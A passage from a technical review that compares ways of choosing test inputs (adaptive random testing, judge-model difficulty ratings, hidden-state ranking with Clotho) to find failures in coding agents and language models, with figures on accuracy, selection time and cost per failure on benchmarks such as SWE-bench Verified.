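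Testers sometimes have results from other agents on the same tasks. Asgari and colleagues tried using these results to choose the tasks for which the share of agents that succeeded was closest to half, since such tasks are good for telling agents apart. This method found 39.8 failures on SWE-bench Verified, well above random selection, but 63.9 on SWE-Bench Pro, well below it. That roughly fits the method's design, because an agent should fail about half of the chosen tasks whatever the overall failure rate. A tester looking for failures would do better to start with the tasks that most other agents failed, but the comparison doesn't include that rule.

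Across all 298 combinations of benchmark and agent, the six methods based on difficulty beat random testing by a statistically significant margin. The agents on a benchmark share its tasks, and TerminalBench supplies 101 of the combinations, so the 298 results are not independent.

### Extra failures and estimation error

Asgari and colleagues use the unweighted success rate on the selected tasks as their estimate for the whole benchmark, so every failure beyond the expected number adds to the error. On SWE-bench Verified, the error was 25.8 points for the five ratings and 3.3 for random testing. The error for random testing is consistent with its standard deviation of 4.0, since the average distance from the mean is about 0.8 standard deviations.

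Category Partition was the most accurate method on SWE-bench Verified, with a median error of 1.8 points. It sorts tasks by features such as the software project, the length of the description and whether the description includes an error report, then takes one task from each category in turn. It had the lowest median error on five of the ten benchmarks, but on USACO its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random testing. The tasks it selected on USACO revealed 46 failures, nine more than random testing found, so the method looks fairly good for finding failures there despite its poor estimate.

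### Why ART helped in one study and not the other

ART found about as many agent failures as random testing on all ten benchmarks. The largest relative difference was on CORE-Bench Hard, where ART found 7.7 failures and random testing found 7.0, so ART found 10% more. The choice of budget doesn't explain the similarity, because the results were also close at all three budgets on SWE-bench Verified. ART found 13.6, 27.4 and 65.1 failures there, and random testing found 14.1, 27.4 and 68.6.

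The difference may come from the distance measure. The agent version used a code embedding model, CodeT5+, and reduced each task description to ten numbers before measuring distances. The closest equivalent on prompt templates is the Sentence-BERT version, which gained only 0.3 points of APFD on average. Asgari and colleagues also tried a distance based on single words and word pairs, similar to 2-grams, which found fewer failures than random testing on SWE-bench Verified (22.7 with the original task text). So neither study found a reliable improvement where the two used similar distances. Compression distance, which did best on prompt templates, has not been tested on the agent benchmarks.

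The type of task probably matters too, because ART works only if inputs that look alike tend to fail together. Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that checks dates. By most text distances, "2019-01-3X" is closer to "2019-01-31" than "1998-12-24" is, but the program should reject "2019-01-3X" and accept the two valid dates. Bug reports raise a similar difficulty, because two similar reports can require very different repairs, and much of what makes a repair hard is in the code, not the report. Neither study measured whether failing inputs lay close together under the distances it used.

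Failure rates could also be part of the explanation. The survey by Huang and colleagues reports that ART does best when failures are rare and fall in a few compact regions. Agents' failures were not rare, ranging from 27% to 77% of tasks depending on the benchmark. Yoon and colleagues don't give failure rates for their templates, but an APFD of 82.6 on the directions task is possible only if at most 35% of its inputs failed. Neither study varied the failure rate while keeping the inputs and the distance the same, which would be needed to test this explanation.

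The two versions of ART also chose tests differently. The version for prompt templates picked the farthest candidate in a random sample, while the version for agents picked the farthest of all the remaining tasks. The second rule is more likely to select unusual tasks, such as one with a very short description, and these may or may not be difficult.

Another result from the agent study raises doubts about variety as a way to find failures. Round Robin, which groups tasks using the same CodeT5+ embeddings and takes one from each group in turn, found 40.7 failures on SWE-bench Verified, far more than ART. But within each group it starts with tasks that have an error trace or a varied vocabulary, and those tasks may be harder. This ordering is the more likely reason for Round Robin's success, since ART spread its choices over the same embeddings without finding extra failures. Randomizing the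 order within each group would test this explanation.

### Predicting which tasks are difficult

*Agent psychometrics* (2026) trained programs to predict which tasks an agent will solve, using an embedding of each task and a judging model's ratings. The predictions had an AUC of 0.84 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.76 on SWE-Bench Pro, and changing the judging model altered these figures by less than 0.01. When the judge could also read the tests that would check the solution, the AUC on SWE-bench Verified rose from 0.797 to 0.833. The judge in the study by Asgari and colleagues doesn't see such tests, so a tester who has them might get a better ranking by showing them to the judge.

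An AUC of 0.84 is not directly comparable with the 0.67 estimated above for the five ratings, because the 0.84 covers many agents at once. A predictor can therefore raise its score by distinguishing strong agents from weak ones. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that this kind of AUC can stay high even when the estimates of task difficulty are poor.

As an extreme example, suppose a strong agent solves 90 of 100 tasks and a weak one solves 10. A predictor that uses no information about the tasks gives every attempt by the strong agent a 90% chance of success and every attempt by the weak agent 10%. Pairing each of the 100 successes with each of the 100 failures makes 10,000 pairs. In 8,100 of them, the strong agent succeeded and the weak one failed, so the predictor ranks them correctly. Another 1,800 are ties, which count half. The AUC is therefore 0.90, but the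 predictor is useless to a tester deciding which tasks to give one agent. That tester needs an AUC computed separately for each agent.

### Ranking inputs by a model's internal values

A tester who can read a model's internal values has another source of information. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clotho*, rank inputs by what happens inside the model before it writes any output. Their method works as follows:

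1. Start with about ten inputs that the model usually handles correctly.
2. Feed every input in the pool to the model and record its hidden state, a long list of internal values, at the last token of the prompt. Take the values from about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers.
3. Reduce each list to a few numbers, and fit a Gaussian mixture to the inputs that passed. This describes where passing inputs lie as a set of overlapping clusters.
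4. Choose ten more inputs to run and label. Half are inputs that the mixture can't clearly assign to one cluster, and half are the inputs farthest from those already labelled, as in ART.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until 500 inputs have labels. Then rank the remaining inputs, putting those least like the passing inputs first.

The ranking doesn't use the output, so it also avoids the problem that confidence scores for a single label don't carry over easily to long generated text. Asgari and colleagues left generative tasks out of their study of code models because of this problem.

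Clotho had an average AUC of 0.716 across three open models and eight tasks, including correcting spelling, repairing data files and finding bugs. About 80 of the 100 inputs it ranked highest failed, whereas about 39 of 100 chosen at random would fail. A simpler method, which describes the passing inputs as one cluster, found about 73 failures. ART on prompt templates scored much lower on a comparable scale. Its average gain of 3.6 points would correspond to an AUC of only 0.57 even if half the inputs in a template's pool failed. But the tasks and models were different, and no experiment has directly compared Clotho with text-based ART.

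Clotho's advantage also shrinks if the budget includes the 500 labelled inputs. A tester who labels 500 inputs and then runs the 100 top-ranked ones has run 600 tests. If the labelled inputs fail at the same rate as the rest, they contribute about 193 failures and the ranked inputs add 80, for a total of 273. Random testing would find about 231 failures in 600 tests, so the lift falls from 2.1 to 1.2. The lift is larger if the tester runs more ranked tests. With 500 ranked tests after the 500 labelled ones, the total would be about 548 failures, compared with 387 for random testing.

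Developers of closed models don't release hidden states, so the researchers also tried rankings from the open models on GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. On average, 42.5 of the top 100 inputs failed, compared with 18.7 of 100 chosen at random. With this approach, the labelling runs use a small open model, which is usually cheaper, though someone still has to judge its outputs. Some rankings didn't transfer. When Mistral 7B ranked the data files for GPT-4o mini to repair, the first 500 contained about 8 failures, compared with about 15 in a random 500.

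A different score might find failures that Clotho misses. The researchers took the inputs on which Llama 3.1 8B failed at least eight runs out of ten and checked which ones ranked in the top quarter by each of three scores: Clotho, the uncertainty of the model's output, and how much its internal values varied between outputs. On the four tasks shown, only 6% to 15% of these inputs ranked in the top quarter by all three scores, while at least 56% did by one or more. The other two scores require the model to generate outputs first, so they reduce the number of outputs a tester has to check but not the number of runs.

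### Time spent choosing tests

Choosing tests takes computing time, which was Arcuri and Briand's main objection to ART. Yoon and colleagues measured this time on a pool of 1,000 news stories averaging 257 characters. Selecting 500 took 67 seconds with compression distance, or about 0.13 seconds per test. Measuring distance only from passing tests cut this to 47 seconds because it required fewer comparisons. Sentence-BERT took 44 seconds and 2-grams took 9 seconds, but both ran on a graphics processor, while the compression program used a single thread.

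Test set diameter took 1,648 seconds to select the same number, about 25 times as long as ART with compression. It selects by removing inputs from the full pool, so smaller selections take even longer. The two methods have almost the same average APFD, so there is little reason to use test set diameter for large pools.

On the news stories, compression-based ART scored 3.1 points above random testing, so the average failing test ran about 31 places earlier. If the tester waits for each test to be selected before running it, selection delays the average failing test by roughly 90 seconds, so ART saves time if running and checking a test takes more than about three seconds. That threshold is lower if the computer selects the next test while the model is answering the current one.

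For Clotho, fitting the mixture to 500 inputs took 4.4 seconds on average, and collecting the hidden states took a few minutes. Generating the full set of outputs took several days, so most of the time goes into getting the labels.

### Dollars per failure

For the agents in the study by Asgari and colleagues, the table shows the median number of failures found at the 20% budget divided by the median cost of running the selected tasks. In the last row, that cost also includes the price of Claude Sonnet 5's ratings ($8.09 for SWE-bench Verified and $6.24 for SWE-bench Multilingual).

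| Method | Verified: failures | Cost | Failures per dollar | Multilingual: failures | Cost | Failures per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.4 | $45 | 0.61 | 19.0 | $37 | 0.51 |
| Category Partition | 29.0 | $47 | 0.62 | 19.0 | $31 | 0.61 |
| Round Robin | 40.7 | $57 | 0.71 | 24.8 | $46 | 0.54 |
| Difficulty score from text features | 34.0 | $61 | 0.56 | 27.0 | $40 | 0.68 |
| Five ratings | 53.0 | $80 | 0.66 | 26.0 | $61 | 0.43 |
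| Five ratings, with the price of rating | 53.0 | $88 | 0.60 | 26.0 | $67 | 0.39 |

On SWE-bench Verified, using the ratings to choose tasks found nearly twice as many failures per test as random testing, but only 9% more per dollar. That 9% advantage disappears once the tester pays for the ratings. Random tasks cost about 45 cents each, so $88 would buy about 196 of them and reveal about 53 failures. They would also give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points.

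On SWE-bench Multilingual, choosing tests by the ratings was worse value than choosing them at random, even without counting the cost of the ratings. The best-value method there used a difficulty score that a program calculates from features of the task's text, such as its length and the number of requirements it lists. This method found 27 failures for $40, with no calls to a judging model. On SWE-bench Verified, the same score did worse than random testing, so a tester can't assume it will be good value on a new benchmark.

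A tester can reuse the ratings for every agent tested on the same benchmark, which spreads their cost. On SWE-bench Verified, choosing tests by these ratings finds more failures per dollar than random testing from the second agent onwards. A cheaper judge would help more. GPT-4o mini rated the same 500 tasks for 21 cents, and methods based on its ratings still ranked above random testing for finding failures across the benchmarks. Neither reusing ratings nor switching to a cheaper judge helps on SWE-bench Multilingual if the selected tasks still cost $61 to run and reveal only 26 failures.

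These figures leave out the cost of checking results, because the benchmarks check them automatically. If a person has to check every result, running fewer tests for each failure becomes much more valuable:

cost per failure = (cost of choosing + cost of running + number of tests × cost of each check) / failures found

If each check cost $5, finding a failure on SWE-bench Verified would cost about $11 with the ratings and $20 with random testing. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it would cost about $14 with the ratings and $18 with random testing. The ratings are cheaper there once a check costs more than about 75 cents, even if the tester pays for the ratings and uses them only once.
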